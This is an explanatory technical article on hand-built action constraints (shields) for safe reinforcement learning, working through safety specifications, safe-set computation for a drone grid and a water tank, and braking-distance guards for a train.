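# Hand-built action constraints for safe reinforcement learning from formal specifications

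## Background: learning by trial, safety specifications and blocked actions

Hand-built action constraints are rules that a person writes to stop a reinforcement learning agent from trying certain actions. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to behave by acting and collecting numerical rewards. Engineers used it to build the Go-playing system AlphaGo and now apply it to robots and cars. The agent makes mistakes as it learns, and some mistakes are too harmful to allow even once. To prevent them, a person writes a precise statement of what must never happen and a simplified description of how the world can respond to each action, then works out a condition that an action must meet before the machine carries it out. A component that enforces such a condition is called a shield. In most published shields, a person supplies only the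 statement and the description, and an algorithm works out the condition.

### Learning by trial

At each step the agent observes the current state (for a delivery drone, its position), picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state from the environment. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the environment as everything outside the agent. The standard mathematical description of this loop is a Markov decision process, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) defines as a finite set of states, an initial state, a finite set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone on a city grid. In a southwest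 wind, the action "north" takes the drone from one particular cell to the cell above with probability p, and into a building with probability 1 − p.

A policy assigns an action to every state. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected return. The return is the sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent does not know the transition probabilities at first, so it has to explore by taking actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict, as well as exploit what it has already found to work.

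### Why a penalty gives no guarantee

The simplest way to discourage an unsafe action is to subtract reward whenever the agent takes it. This cannot prevent the first accidents during training, because the agent has to crash to learn that crashing is penalized. Könighofer and colleagues add that the penalty still doesn't guarantee safety once the agent has stopped exploring and acts on its best knowledge.

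Penalizing unsafe actions may not prevent them, partly because the agent maximizes expected return. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 extra points but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash, which carries a penalty of 1,000. The expected loss is 1 point, so the best policy takes the shortcut every time and crashes about once in a thousand trips. A penalty of 100,000 would reverse the choice, but the designer has to set the right penalty for every situation the agent may meet. Discounting makes this harder because, with γ = 0.9, a penalty fifty steps away counts for about half a percent of its full value.

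Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) list further faults in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If a reward function leaves out some detail, the agent may collect reward through behavior that its designers would call unsafe. Even with a correct reward function, trained agents struggle in states unlike those they trained on. An agent may also learn to act safely but neglect its task. Penalties have the advantage of needing no model of the environment, and Krasowski and colleagues see high potential for such methods where an unsafe action does no major damage. The case for blocking actions outright is limited to settings where an unsafe action does major damage.

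### Safety, liveness and the language of specifications

"Never do anything dangerous" is too vague to enforce, so shields rely on a definition of safety from the theory of concurrent programs. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property P is a safety property if every execution that violates P has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can bring back into P. Avoiding collisions is a safety property because once a drone has collided with something, nothing it does afterwards can make the flight collision-free.

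Liveness properties, in contrast to safety properties, require that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as one that every finite behavior can still be extended to satisfy. For example, a drone that has circled for an hour may still arrive. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so "deliver the parcel without hitting anything" combines the safety property of never hitting anything with the liveness property of eventually delivering the parcel.

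A shield is well suited to enforcing the collision requirement, since it can check a finite history against the specification and block the action that would complete a violation. For the arrival requirement, the shield has no definite moment to intervene, because the agent might still arrive without help. Könighofer and colleagues describe ways around this. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, because "reach the target within 30 minutes" fails at an identifiable minute. A shield can also block actions that would make arrival impossible, such as draining the battery. This is enough if the agent can be relied on to eventually try every action the shield allows.

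Engineers usually write such specifications in linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". A traffic-light controller from *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) illustrates these operators. It sets the lights at a crossing between a highway and a farm road.

The operator G means "always". The formula G ¬(highway green ∧ farm road green) holds if the two roads never have a green light at the same step. X means "next". The formula G(highway green → X ¬farm road green) holds if, whenever the highway has a green light, the farm road does not have one at the next step. This forces an all-red phase when the green light passes from the highway to the farm road. F means "eventually", and F(farm road green) holds if the farm road gets a green light at some point. This last formula expresses liveness, because no finite record of red lights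 can refute it. Alechina and Logan's lecture slides, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, give a fragment of the logic in which every formula expresses a safety property. Formulas in this fragment use only G, X, "and" and "or", and apply "not" only to basic propositions.

The rule against two green lights applies to each moment separately. The rule about the all-red phase requires memory, because whether the farm road may turn green depends on what the highway light showed one step earlier. Alshiekh and colleagues give a water-tank example that also requires memory, in which a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. To handle such rules, one can translate the formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that tracks the relevant history, and add its state to the state of the environment. Any safety specification then reduces to a list of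 combined states that the system must never enter.

### Shields and three ways to intervene

A shield that kept both roads at red forever would satisfy both safety rules at the crossing but be useless. Bloem and colleagues therefore require that the controller and shield together satisfy the specification even when the controller errs, and that the shield change the controller's output only when necessary and as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues adapt the second requirement to learning agents as minimal interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only if, according to the environment model, it could lead to a violation that the agent can no longer prevent.

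"Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" describes two positions for the shield. A pre-shield ("preemptive" in the paper) gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield ("post-posed") checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. With a pre-shield, the learning algorithm still makes the final choice, but it must be able to handle a changing list of actions, as versions of common algorithms such as deep Q-learning can. A post-shield works without adapting the algorithm, and even works on a finished policy that no longer learns.

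The drawback of replacing a blocked action is that it is unclear whether the action the agent chose or the one the machine performed should get credit for the result. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two schemes, punishing the refused action or giving it the reward that the substitute earned. Under both, the final policy may still contain unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay in place after training. According to Könighofer and colleagues, algorithms that converge on ordinary Markov decision processes still converge with a shield whose corrections do not change over time.

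Krasowski and colleagues classify safe reinforcement learning methods by what they do to the agent's action. They start from a function φ(s, a) that equals 1 if a verification method has shown action a to be safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The function may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one.

A pre-shield masks the actions that φ rules out. Suppose a driving agent would accelerate with probability 0.5, hold its speed with probability 0.3 and brake with probability 0.2. If φ rules out accelerating, masking sets that probability to zero and rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4.

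Replacement and projection both change an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. Replacement substitutes either a random safe action or a fallback such as braking. A fallback is the only workable choice when there is too little time to compute the whole set of safe actions. Projection substitutes the safe action nearest to the one chosen. For example, if the agent chooses an acceleration of 3 m/s² and the limit is 1 m/s², projection reduces it to 1 m/s². This preserves most of the agent's intended action, but it requires a measure of distance between actions, which a list like "open the valve, close the valve" may not have. Projection also makes the agent try actions at the edge of the safe range far more often than those inside it.

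### Safe sets, dangerous states and invariants

Checking only whether an action immediately violates the specification is too weak a test. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car violates nothing until it goes over, but well before the edge it reaches a point where even full braking can't stop it in time. That state is dangerous, meaning that no violation has occurred but the environment can force one whatever the agent does. The safe set contains the states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the modeled environment does. Game theorists call this set the winning region because they treat the problem as a game between the agent and a hostile environment.

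Alechina and Logan give a small example with states 0, 1 and 2, of which only 2 breaks the specification, and two actions, "stay" and "go". State 1 is dangerous because the environment can move to state 2 after either action. In state 0, the agent can remain there by choosing "stay". The safe set is therefore {0}, and the only action a shield may allow is "stay". A shield that looked only one step ahead would also allow "go", because it leads at worst to state 1, which does not itself break the specification.

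A person who writes a rule by hand seldom lists states in this way and usually uses an invariant instead. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start, implies safety, and remains true after every allowed action, for example "the car can still stop before the edge". The guard on an action is the condition under which the rule allows it. For "accelerate", the guard is that the car could still stop before the edge after accelerating until the next decision. Every state that satisfies the invariant must also have at least one allowed action, or the agent could have no action to take. A specification is realizable if some safe action always exists under the given model. If it is not realizable, Könighofer and colleagues see no practical option except to lower the safety requirements.

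Every state that satisfies such an invariant belongs to the safe set, since the agent can stay among these states forever, but the safe set may also contain other states. For example, a cautious author might require the car to keep twice its stopping distance from the edge. This rule would be just as safe, but it would block many actions that the agent could have taken without risk. A hand-built constraint can be correct and still fall well short of minimal interference.

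### Origins

The idea of blocking actions to satisfy a specification is older than its use in machine learning. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) recalls that around 1980 engineers designed the logic of factories and traffic systems partly "by hand", alternating trial and error with informal checks. Ramadge and Wonham replaced this with a procedure in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987). The procedure uses a model of the plant and a description of legal behavior to find a supervisor that disables certain events and otherwise leaves the plant as free as possible. The reception was cool, and one journal reviewer declared that finite automata "have no place in control engineering". In 2015, Bloem and colleagues applied a related idea to hardware, using a computed shield to correct the outputs of a circuit too complex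 to verify. Two papers presented in 2018 applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the computed shield. Fulton and Platzer, who had studied cars and other physical machines, restricted the agent to the choices of a controller that they had written and proved safe, as described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*.

### Who writes which part

An expert may supply the safety specification, the environment model and the rule for allowing actions. Automatic shield synthesis computes the rule from the specification and the model, and Alshiekh and colleagues assume that a model is already available. In the older practice of proving a controller safe, people supply all three. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes how the engineer designs a mathematical model, uses it to construct a control program,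 writes the safety specification and proves that the program respects it.

| Work | Safety specification | Environment model | Rule for allowing actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramadge and Wonham | Written by a person | Written by a person | Computed |
| Bloem and colleagues | Written by a person | None; any input may occur | Computed |
| Alshiekh and colleagues | Written by a person | Written by a person | Computed |
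| Fulton and Platzer | Written by a person | Written by a person | Written by a person |

Only Fulton and Platzer's rule is hand-built in the full sense, and even they used software for part of it. They wrote the controller's options and guards, along with differential equations for the cars' motion, and verified all of it with KeYmaera X, a program for constructing and checking proofs. Another tool, ModelPlex, then turned the controller into a formula that the computer evaluates before each action. Few methods in the field work this way. Krasowski and colleagues list 21 general-purpose methods with hard guarantees, including their own, and only three rely on theorem proving.

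Computation finds the whole safe set without requiring an expert to search for an invariant, but it scales poorly. Wonham and colleagues note that ten machines with five states each give a combined model of about ten million states, and Alechina and Logan put the worst-case complexity of building a shield at double exponential in the length of the specification. A guard written as an inequality over speed and distance does not grow with the number of states it covers, but it takes an expert who understands the machine to write one, and the inequality must be proved correct.

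## Writing constraints for a finite world: a grid and a water tank

When the safety-relevant part of the world has only a few hundred states, a person can work out the whole safe set on paper, using the same calculation as shield-synthesis programs. The result often gives a short inequality that can replace a long table of states. Two published examples are small enough to solve by hand, a drone flying past a building from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and a hot-water tank from Alshiekh and colleagues. In both, the researchers wrote the specification and the environment model themselves and used a program to compute the rule.

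### The procedure

The manual procedure has eight steps.

1. List the hazards, meaning the states that the system must never be in.
2. Choose the few features of the world that bear on those hazards and drop the rest.
3. Write the specification in terms of those features.
4. For every state and action, write down each outcome that the environment may produce.
5. Mark the states that violate the specification.
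6. Go through the unmarked states and mark any in which every action may lead to a marked state. Repeat until a full pass adds nothing.
7. In each state that is still unmarked, forbid every action that may lead to a marked state.
8. Check that each unmarked state keeps at least one allowed action and that the system starts in an unmarked state.

In symbols, let Post(s, a) be the set of states that may follow when the agent takes action a in state s, and let D₀ be the set of violating states. Each pass of step 6 computes

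D₍ₖ₊₁₎ = Dₖ ∪ {s : for every action a, Post(s, a) contains a state in Dₖ}.

The passes stop when the set no longer grows, which must happen because there are finitely many states. If D is the final set, the rule allows action a in state s exactly when Post(s, a) contains no state in D.

Steps 5 to 7 are mechanical, and so is step 8 if the author keeps the full table, because step 6 has already marked every state without a safe action. If the author replaces the table with an inequality, step 8 becomes a necessary check, because the inequality may be slightly stricter than the table and leave the agent with no allowed action in some states.

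The early steps take judgment. To list the hazards, an author can borrow from hazard analysis, a branch of safety engineering. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) applies three criteria from the safety engineers Leveson and Thomas. A hazard must be a state of the system itself, not a faulty component or a condition of the surroundings. It must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. It must also be a state to prevent altogether, which excludes any state the system normally has to pass through to do its job.

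Senczyszyn and colleagues use the example of a drone that delivers packages in a forest. The losses to prevent are injury, property damage, a wrecked drone and a failed mission. The hazards are coming too close to an obstacle, failing to recover from an excessive maneuver and failing to reach the destination. From the obstacle hazard they derive the constraint that the drone must stay at least 0.25 meters from anything it meets. Strong wind is not on the list because it is a condition of the surroundings, which belongs in step 4 as a cause of bad outcomes. Failing to reach the destination meets the criteria, but it is a failure of liveness, so preventing it with a shield requires a workaround such as a deadline or a ban on actions that would make arrival impossible. Senczyszyn and colleagues use their list to test and retrain a drone, but they do not build a shield from it.

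The choice of features determines whether the rest of the work can be done on paper. For a drone that must not hit buildings, Könighofer and colleagues leave out the temperature and the delivery address. In an Atari submarine game, the agent of Alshiekh and colleagues learns from screen images, while their shield needs only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers it has picked up. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that simplifying an environment while preserving the guarantee takes considerable modeling expertise.

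Alshiekh and colleagues require the model to cover every sequence of events that the real environment can produce, and they let it cover others as well. Forgetting a possible outcome in the table can make the rule unsafe, while including one that never happens only makes the rule stricter than it needs to be.

### A drone beside a building

The drone flies over a grid with columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F, and its specification forbids entering a cell with a building. Cells 5A and 5B hold a building. A southwest wind may push the drone toward the northeast. In the part of the model that Könighofer and colleagues draw in detail, the drone has two actions, north and east, and the wind may turn either into a diagonal move. From 3A, north leads to 3B or 4B, and east leads to 4A or 4B.

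The original model attaches a probability to each outcome. To get a rule with an absolute guarantee, Könighofer and colleagues remove the probabilities and treat the wind as an opponent that picks whichever outcome is worse. One reason is that there may not be enough data to estimate the probabilities.

Suppose the building fills column 5 from row A to row D and the rest of the grid is open air. A drone that moves only north and east can't hit the building once it reaches row E, because it can't turn back. Only the cells in columns 1 to 4 of rows A to D need attention.

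The first pass marks 4A, 4B and 4C. In 4A, going north may lead to 5B, and going east leads to 5A or 5B, so neither action is safe. The same reasoning applies to 4B and 4C. Cell 4D stays unmarked because going north leads only to 4E or 5E, and both are clear.

The second pass marks 3A and 3B. In 3B, for instance, both actions may end in 4C. Cell 3C stays unmarked because north leads to 3D or 4D. The third pass marks 2A, where both actions may end in 3B. The fourth pass marks no new cells, because north from 1A leads to 1B or 2B, which are both unmarked. The table shows which pass marks each dangerous cell and which actions the rule allows in the others.

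| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | north, east | north, east | north, east | north | building |
| C | north, east | north, east | north | pass 1 | building |
| B | north, east | north | pass 2 | pass 1 | building |
| A | north | pass 3 | pass 2 | pass 1 | building |

Cell 2A is dangerous even though two open cells separate it from the nearest building. If the wind diverts three moves in a row, the drone goes from 2A to 3B, then 4C, then into the building at 5D. The agent can't prevent this, because the wind can turn either of its actions into the same diagonal move. A rule that checked only for buildings in neighboring cells would let the drone fly from 1A to 2A, and if the wind then carried it to 4C, no safe action would remain.

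The marked cells form a staircase that a person looking at the table can describe with one inequality. If the rows are numbered so that A is 1, B is 2 and so on, a cell to the left of the building is safe exactly when its row number is at least its column number. This condition is an invariant. North always preserves it, because the row number goes up by one and the column number by at most one. East may raise the column number and leave the row number unchanged, so its guard is that the row number must be greater than the column number. This guard matches the table, where east is missing along the diagonal from 1A to 4D. After a shift in the numbering, the same inequality would work beside a building a hundred rows high, whereas the table would grow to thousands of cells.

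The result depends on which actions the model includes. The full grid also lets the drone fly south and west. If the model included a westward move that the wind could not divert, the drone could retreat from 4A to 3A, and none of the open cells would be dangerous. The rule would then only have to forbid north and east in 4A, 4B and 4C, and east in 4D. Leaving out an action that the drone has makes the rule stricter than necessary, but still safe.

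### What the worst case costs

Cells 2A and 4A get the same mark, although their risks are very different. Suppose the wind diverts 5 percent of moves, the figure Könighofer and colleagues use in one of their demonstrations. From 4A, the drone's best option is to fly north, but it needs three undiverted moves in a row and crashes 14 percent of the time. From 2A, a drone that keeps flying north crashes only if the wind diverts three moves in a row, which happens once in 8,000 attempts.

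Könighofer and colleagues also describe a probabilistic rule that makes this distinction. It allows an action if the agent can then keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps at or below a threshold ε. With ε at 3 percent, the drone may fly north from 2A, 3A and 3B, and only the three cells beside the building remain dangerous.

The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the total risk over several decisions can exceed it. In another of their examples, one action brings a 10 percent chance of disaster each time the agent takes it, and the specification tolerates 10 percent over four steps. Taking the action once is acceptable. But the rule counts only future risk, so it allows the same action again at the next step, and an agent that takes it four times runs a 34 percent risk of disaster. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) avoid this in *RECREG*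 by giving each step of a T-step episode a threshold of ε/T, where ε is the total allowance.

The worst-case rule is much easier to apply by hand because it needs no probabilities. The author only has to check whether an outcome can happen. It is also the natural choice when even a rare violation is unacceptable.

### The water tank

The tank in Alshiekh and colleagues' example holds up to 100 liters of hot water. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. The heater's energy use depends on how full the tank is, but the exact relationship is unknown, so the agent has to learn it. Each second, 1 to 2 liters flow in if the valve is open and none if it is closed, while users draw off 0 to 1 liter in either case. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

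Alshiekh and colleagues write this specification in temporal logic:

```
G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)
```

The first line keeps the water level between the limits. The second line applies whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, and it requires the valve to stay closed for two more steps, three in total. The last line imposes the same delay after the valve opens.

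The relevant features are the level, the valve setting and the time since the last switch. As in the published model, the level can be counted in whole liters, so the safe levels run from 1 to 99. Subtracting the outflow from the inflow gives the possible changes in level. With the valve open, the level rises by at least 1 − 1 = 0 and at most 2 − 0 = 2 liters a second. With the valve closed, it falls by between 0 and 1 liters a second. Alechina and Logan's lecture slides simplify the rise to between 1 and 2 liters, but the rule stays the same because its limits depend only on the largest rise and the largest fall.

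Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, users draw nothing and the level rises by 3 × 2 = 6 liters. The level must not exceed 99 liters, so the agent may open the valve only at 93 liters or below. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which users could draw 3 liters. At least 1 liter must remain, so the agent may close the valve only at 4 liters or above.

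A rule that checked only one second ahead would set the limits in the wrong place. It would allow the agent to open the valve at 97 liters, because the level one second later would be at most 99. But the valve must then stay open for two more seconds, and the level may reach 101 after the first of them. The agent would have to either risk an overflow or break the valve rule. The one-second check would also allow closing the valve at 2 liters, and the tank may be empty two seconds later. Testing could easily miss these failures. For example, if users draw a liter a second while the inflow is at its slowest, the level stays at 97 after the agent opens the valve.

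The two limits apply when the valve switches. Finding out whether the agent also needs guards for leaving the valve as it is requires running the full marking. Alshiekh and colleagues distinguish six valve conditions: open or closed for one second, two seconds, or three or more. The marking starts from the violating levels (0, and 100 or above) and from any switch that comes too early.

On the first pass, levels 98 and 99 are dangerous if the valve has been open for one or two seconds, because it must stay open and the level may reach 100. Level 1 is dangerous if the valve has been closed for one or two seconds. On the second pass, levels 96 and 97 become dangerous if the valve has been open for one second, because a second later the level may be 98 or 99 with the valve still locked open. Level 2 becomes dangerous if the valve has been closed for one second. The third pass adds nothing, so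 only nine combinations of level and valve condition are dangerous.

| Valve condition | Dangerous levels | Levels at which the valve may be open next | Levels at which the valve may be closed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for 1 second | 96 to 99 | 1 to 95 | none |
| Open for 2 seconds | 98 and 99 | 1 to 97 | none |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | none | 1 to 97 | 4 to 99 |
| Closed for 1 second | 1 and 2 | none | 3 to 99 |
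| Closed for 2 seconds | 1 | none | 2 to 99 |
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | none | 1 to 93 | 2 to 99 |

The marking confirms 93 and 4 and adds two guards. Once the valve is free to switch, the agent may leave it open only up to 97 liters and may leave it closed only down to 2. The table also settles step 8. When the valve is free, at least one choice remains at every level, because an open valve may stay open up to 97 liters or close at 4 and above, and a closed valve may open up to 93 or stay closed at 2 and above. While the valve is locked, the agent has only one choice, which is safe if the switch obeyed the rule. If the agent opens the valve at 93 liters, the level reaches at most 95, 97 and 99 liters over the next three seconds, each within the safe range for its row.

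The program of Alshiekh and colleagues reached the same thresholds by solving a game between the agent and the environment. The game has 602 states, of which 600 pair a level from 0 to 99 with one of six valve conditions. All violations share one of the remaining states, and all events that the model rules out share the other. The shield keeps the valve from opening above 93 liters, and when the tank runs low it keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. They illustrate the lower limit with an excerpt from the game. If the agent closes a free valve at level 3, the level may fall to 2, then 1, and then cause a violation. It may also stay at 3 if nobody draws water, but the agent can't count on that, so the shield blocks the action.

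Here the hand-built rule is as permissive as the computed one because the tank has only one changing quantity and the worst case is always the same extreme flow. With two connected tanks, the rule's author would have to consider how the delays of both valves overlap, and a simple pair of thresholds might forbid many harmless actions.

### Rules that need memory

The tank's six valve conditions store the history that the valve rule depends on. A grid world from Alshiekh and colleagues gives a simpler case. A robot moves around a 9-by-9 grid with four bombs and must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The author adds a counter that starts at 0, rises by 1 after each step that ends on a bomb, and resets to 0 after any other step. The counter is a small automaton with the states 0, 1, 2 and "violated", which it enters at a count of 3. The full state is then a pair such as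 (cell, 2). When the counter is at 2, the rule forbids every move that ends on a bomb, but at 0 or 1 such a move doesn't immediately break the specification.

A pair with a count below 3 may still be dangerous, and backward marking works on pairs the same way it did on cells. Suppose a corridor one cell wide has three bombs in a row. A robot that enters from the left stands on the left-hand bomb with a count of 1. If it moves to the middle bomb, the count is 2, and both neighboring cells hold bombs, so every move brings the count to 3. The pair (middle bomb, 2) is therefore dangerous, and the rule must turn the robot back while it is still on the left-hand bomb. With only two bombs in a row, the robot could walk straight through.

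Goodall and Belardinelli state the construction in general. If a finite automaton can recognize every finite history that breaks a safety specification for good, an author can pair the automaton's state q with the world's state s. When the world moves to s′, the automaton moves to

q′ = Δ(q, L(s′)),

where L(s′) lists the relevant facts about the new state, such as "on a bomb", and Δ is the automaton's transition function. The construction also covers some rules that linear temporal logic can't express, such as one that lets a valve switch only on even-numbered seconds.

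Memory multiplies the number of states. The bomb counter turns 81 cells into 243 pairs of cell and counter value, not counting violations, and a second rule with its own counter would multiply them again. A person can handle this as long as the guards depend on the counters in a simple way. In the tank, three rows of the table differ only by 2 liters for each second left on the lock.

The agent should also see the counter. Alshiekh and colleagues assume that the learner receives the shield's state along with the environment's state. Without it, the agent may find that the shield allows a move in a cell on one visit and forbids the same move on the next, and it cannot predict which will happen. The environment's state is usually enough for a specification that applies to each moment separately, such as avoiding buildings.

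### From the rule to an action mask

A learning program takes the finished rule as a mask, a list with one true or false entry for each action. In the software of Pranger and Könighofer, a pre-shield looks up the current state in a computed table and passes the mask to the learning algorithm before every choice. A hand-built rule can compute the mask directly from its guards. For the water tank, this takes a few lines:

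```
function mask(level, valve, seconds):
    locked = (seconds < 3)
    if valve is open:
        may_open  = locked or level <= 97
        may_close = (not locked) and level >= 4
    else:
        may_open  = (not locked) and level <= 93
        may_close = locked or level >= 2
    return [may_open, may_close]

repeat every second:
    level   = measured level, rounded down to a whole liter
    allowed = mask(level, valve, seconds)
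    action  = agent's choice among the allowed actions
    set the valve to action and wait one second
    if action changed the valve: seconds = 1
    otherwise:                   seconds = seconds + 1
```

The variable "seconds" holds how long the valve has been in its current setting, which is the only memory the rule needs. The drone's mask is even shorter. To the left of the building, it always allows north, and it allows east when the row number exceeds the column number. A post-shield can use the same function to check the agent's choice and find a substitute.

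The line that rounds the level connects the real tank to the model. Pranger and Könighofer call this connection a translation function, and users of their software have to write it themselves. Rounding down is safe for all four guards. A reading of 93.8 liters becomes 93, so the agent may open the valve, and the level rises to 99.8 at worst. A reading of 3.9 becomes 3, so the agent is not allowed to close the valve, although closing it would have left 0.9 liters. Rounding to the nearest liter would be a mistake. A reading of 97.6 would become 98, which would block a harmless action, and 3.5 would become 4, which would allow the level to fall to 0.5, and that is empty in the whole-liter model.

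The author also has to decide what the program does in a state that the model rules out. Suppose the valve opened one second ago and the sensor reads 98 liters. This can't happen if the inflow stays below 2 liters a second, as the model assumes, so either the inflow is faster or the sensor is wrong. Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield allows the least risky actions when none meets the threshold. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues treats any behavior outside the model as a win for the agent and stops restricting it, which Alechina and Logan call a "debatable choice". The mask above would keep the valve open, because the three-second lock is still in force. If the author considers a flood worse than a worn valve, they can add a line that closes an open valve at 98 liters or more, regardless of the counter. This line doesn't change what the agent may do as long as the model is correct.

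## Writing constraints for moving machines: braking distances and guards

A train's position and speed can take any value within a range, so no finite table can list all its states. Rounding both quantities would make the table finite but enormous. For 10 kilometers of track and speeds up to 50 m/s, steps of one centimeter and one centimeter per second give five billion entries. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, estimates that writing out ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, would have taken a program with about half a trillion cases.

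The backward marking that worked for the grid and the water tank may also never finish. Each pass marks states one decision further from a violation. A faster train takes longer to stop, so if the model sets no top speed, every pass marks new states.

A formula avoids both problems. It also uses variables instead of fixed numbers, so the same rule covers a train with weaker brakes or a slower computer, whereas a table would need to be recomputed.

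### From a fallback action to a guard

To find the formula, an expert picks a fallback action that the machine can always take, such as full braking, and works out the states from which that action still prevents a violation. The rule allows any other action only if the machine will still be in one of those states at the end of the control cycle, the time between one decision and the next.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the example of a train that must stop before a point set by the network's scheduler. At each decision it can either brake or accelerate. The model has six quantities:

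- x is the train's position along the track, in meters.
- v is its speed, in meters per second.
- e is the farthest position it may reach.
- A is its acceleration when it speeds up.
- B is the rate at which it slows down when it brakes.
- T is the longest possible control cycle, in seconds.

A train that brakes from speed v takes v/B seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2B) meters. Braking therefore still works as long as

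x + v²/(2B) ≤ e.

Now suppose the train accelerates for a full cycle. It covers vT + AT²/2 meters and reaches a speed of v + AT, from which it needs (v + AT)²/(2B) meters to stop. Putting the new position and speed into the condition above gives the guard on accelerating:

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

Braking needs no guard, because each meter the train travels while braking shortens its remaining braking distance by a meter. Cycles shorter than T seconds also need no separate rule, because a train that accelerates for less time travels less far and gains less speed.

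A train moving at 20 m/s, with A = 0.5 m/s², B = 1 m/s² and T = 1 s, stops in 200 meters if it brakes at once. If it first accelerates for one second, it covers 20.25 meters and reaches 20.5 m/s, then needs another 210.1 meters to stop. The rule therefore allows it to accelerate only if at least 230.4 meters of track remain.

Comparing the track ahead with the current braking distance would not be enough. With 210 meters left, the train could stop if it braked immediately. If it accelerated for one second before braking, it would have 189.75 meters left but need 210.1 meters to stop, so it would overrun the limit by about 20 meters.

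In this model, no action stops the train sooner than full braking. The safe states are therefore exactly those from which full braking works, and the guard achieves minimal interference. But the model leaves out coasting, so a train with 225 meters left has to brake at full strength even though it could coast for another second and still stop within 220 meters. An expert can add coasting as a third action, guarded by the same formula with A set to zero.

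### Writing the train as a hybrid program

To prove such a guard correct, the expert needs to describe the controller and the physics in one language. Platzer and his colleagues use hybrid programs, which combine ordinary program steps with differential equations. The train model of Feng and colleagues has four parts:

```
Init  =  A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ x + v²/(2B) ≤ e
Ctrl  =  (a := −B)
         ∪ (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e); a := A)
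Plant =  t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
Safe  =  x ≤ e
```

In the controller, := sets a value, ∪ means that the program may take either branch, ? marks a test, and a semicolon means "and then". The first branch sets the acceleration a to −B. The second begins with a test and sets a to A only if the test succeeds.

The third part, which engineers call the plant, describes the motion. Position changes at rate v, speed changes at rate a, and t is a clock. The conditions after the & sign hold throughout the motion. The condition t ≤ T lets the motion run for at most T seconds before the controller acts again, and v ≥ 0 keeps a braking train from rolling backward after it stops.

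The four parts fit together in a single formula:

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe.

The star means that the controller and the plant take turns any number of times. The square brackets mean "after every possible run", and the arrow means "if … then". The formula therefore means that if the train starts where it can still stop, it never passes e, however long it runs and whichever branches it takes. The formula is written in differential dynamic logic, and an expert can prove it in KeYmaera X with the invariant x + v²/(2B) ≤ e.

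People wrote all three parts of this constraint by hand. Safe is the specification, Plant is the environment model, and the test in Ctrl is the rule for allowing actions.

### Leaving the choice to the learner

When more than 230.4 meters of track remain in the example, the controller permits both of its branches, and the model does not determine which one the train takes. The controller is therefore nondeterministic, and a learning agent can choose among the actions it permits to improve the train's speed, energy use or comfort.

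Fulton and Platzer explain that this division of labor is useful because a safety proof covers a whole set of actions but usually doesn't show which is best. Their model of adaptive cruise control, for example, permits a follower car to widen its gap to the leader at every step. This is safe, but the follower soon loses sight of the leader. The agent has to learn from rewards when to close the gap.

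Because the proof covers every run, it covers any policy that stays within the permitted choices. The expert doesn't need to know how the agent will drive, or to redo the proof when the agent learns. The model can also include things the agent doesn't control. In the highway model from *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025), the other car can brake or accelerate at any rate up to its limits.

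### From the controller to a yes/no monitor

To filter actions, the learning program needs a yes or no for each one, like the function φ of Krasowski and colleagues. Fulton and Platzer get it from a controller monitor, which returns true if the controller permits the proposed action in the current state. For the train, if a⁺ stands for the proposed acceleration, the monitor is

a⁺ = −B, or (a⁺ = A and x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e).

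At 20 m/s with 240 meters left, the monitor returns true for both braking and accelerating. With 225 meters left, it returns true only for braking. Evaluating the monitor for every action produces the same kind of mask as the one for the water tank.

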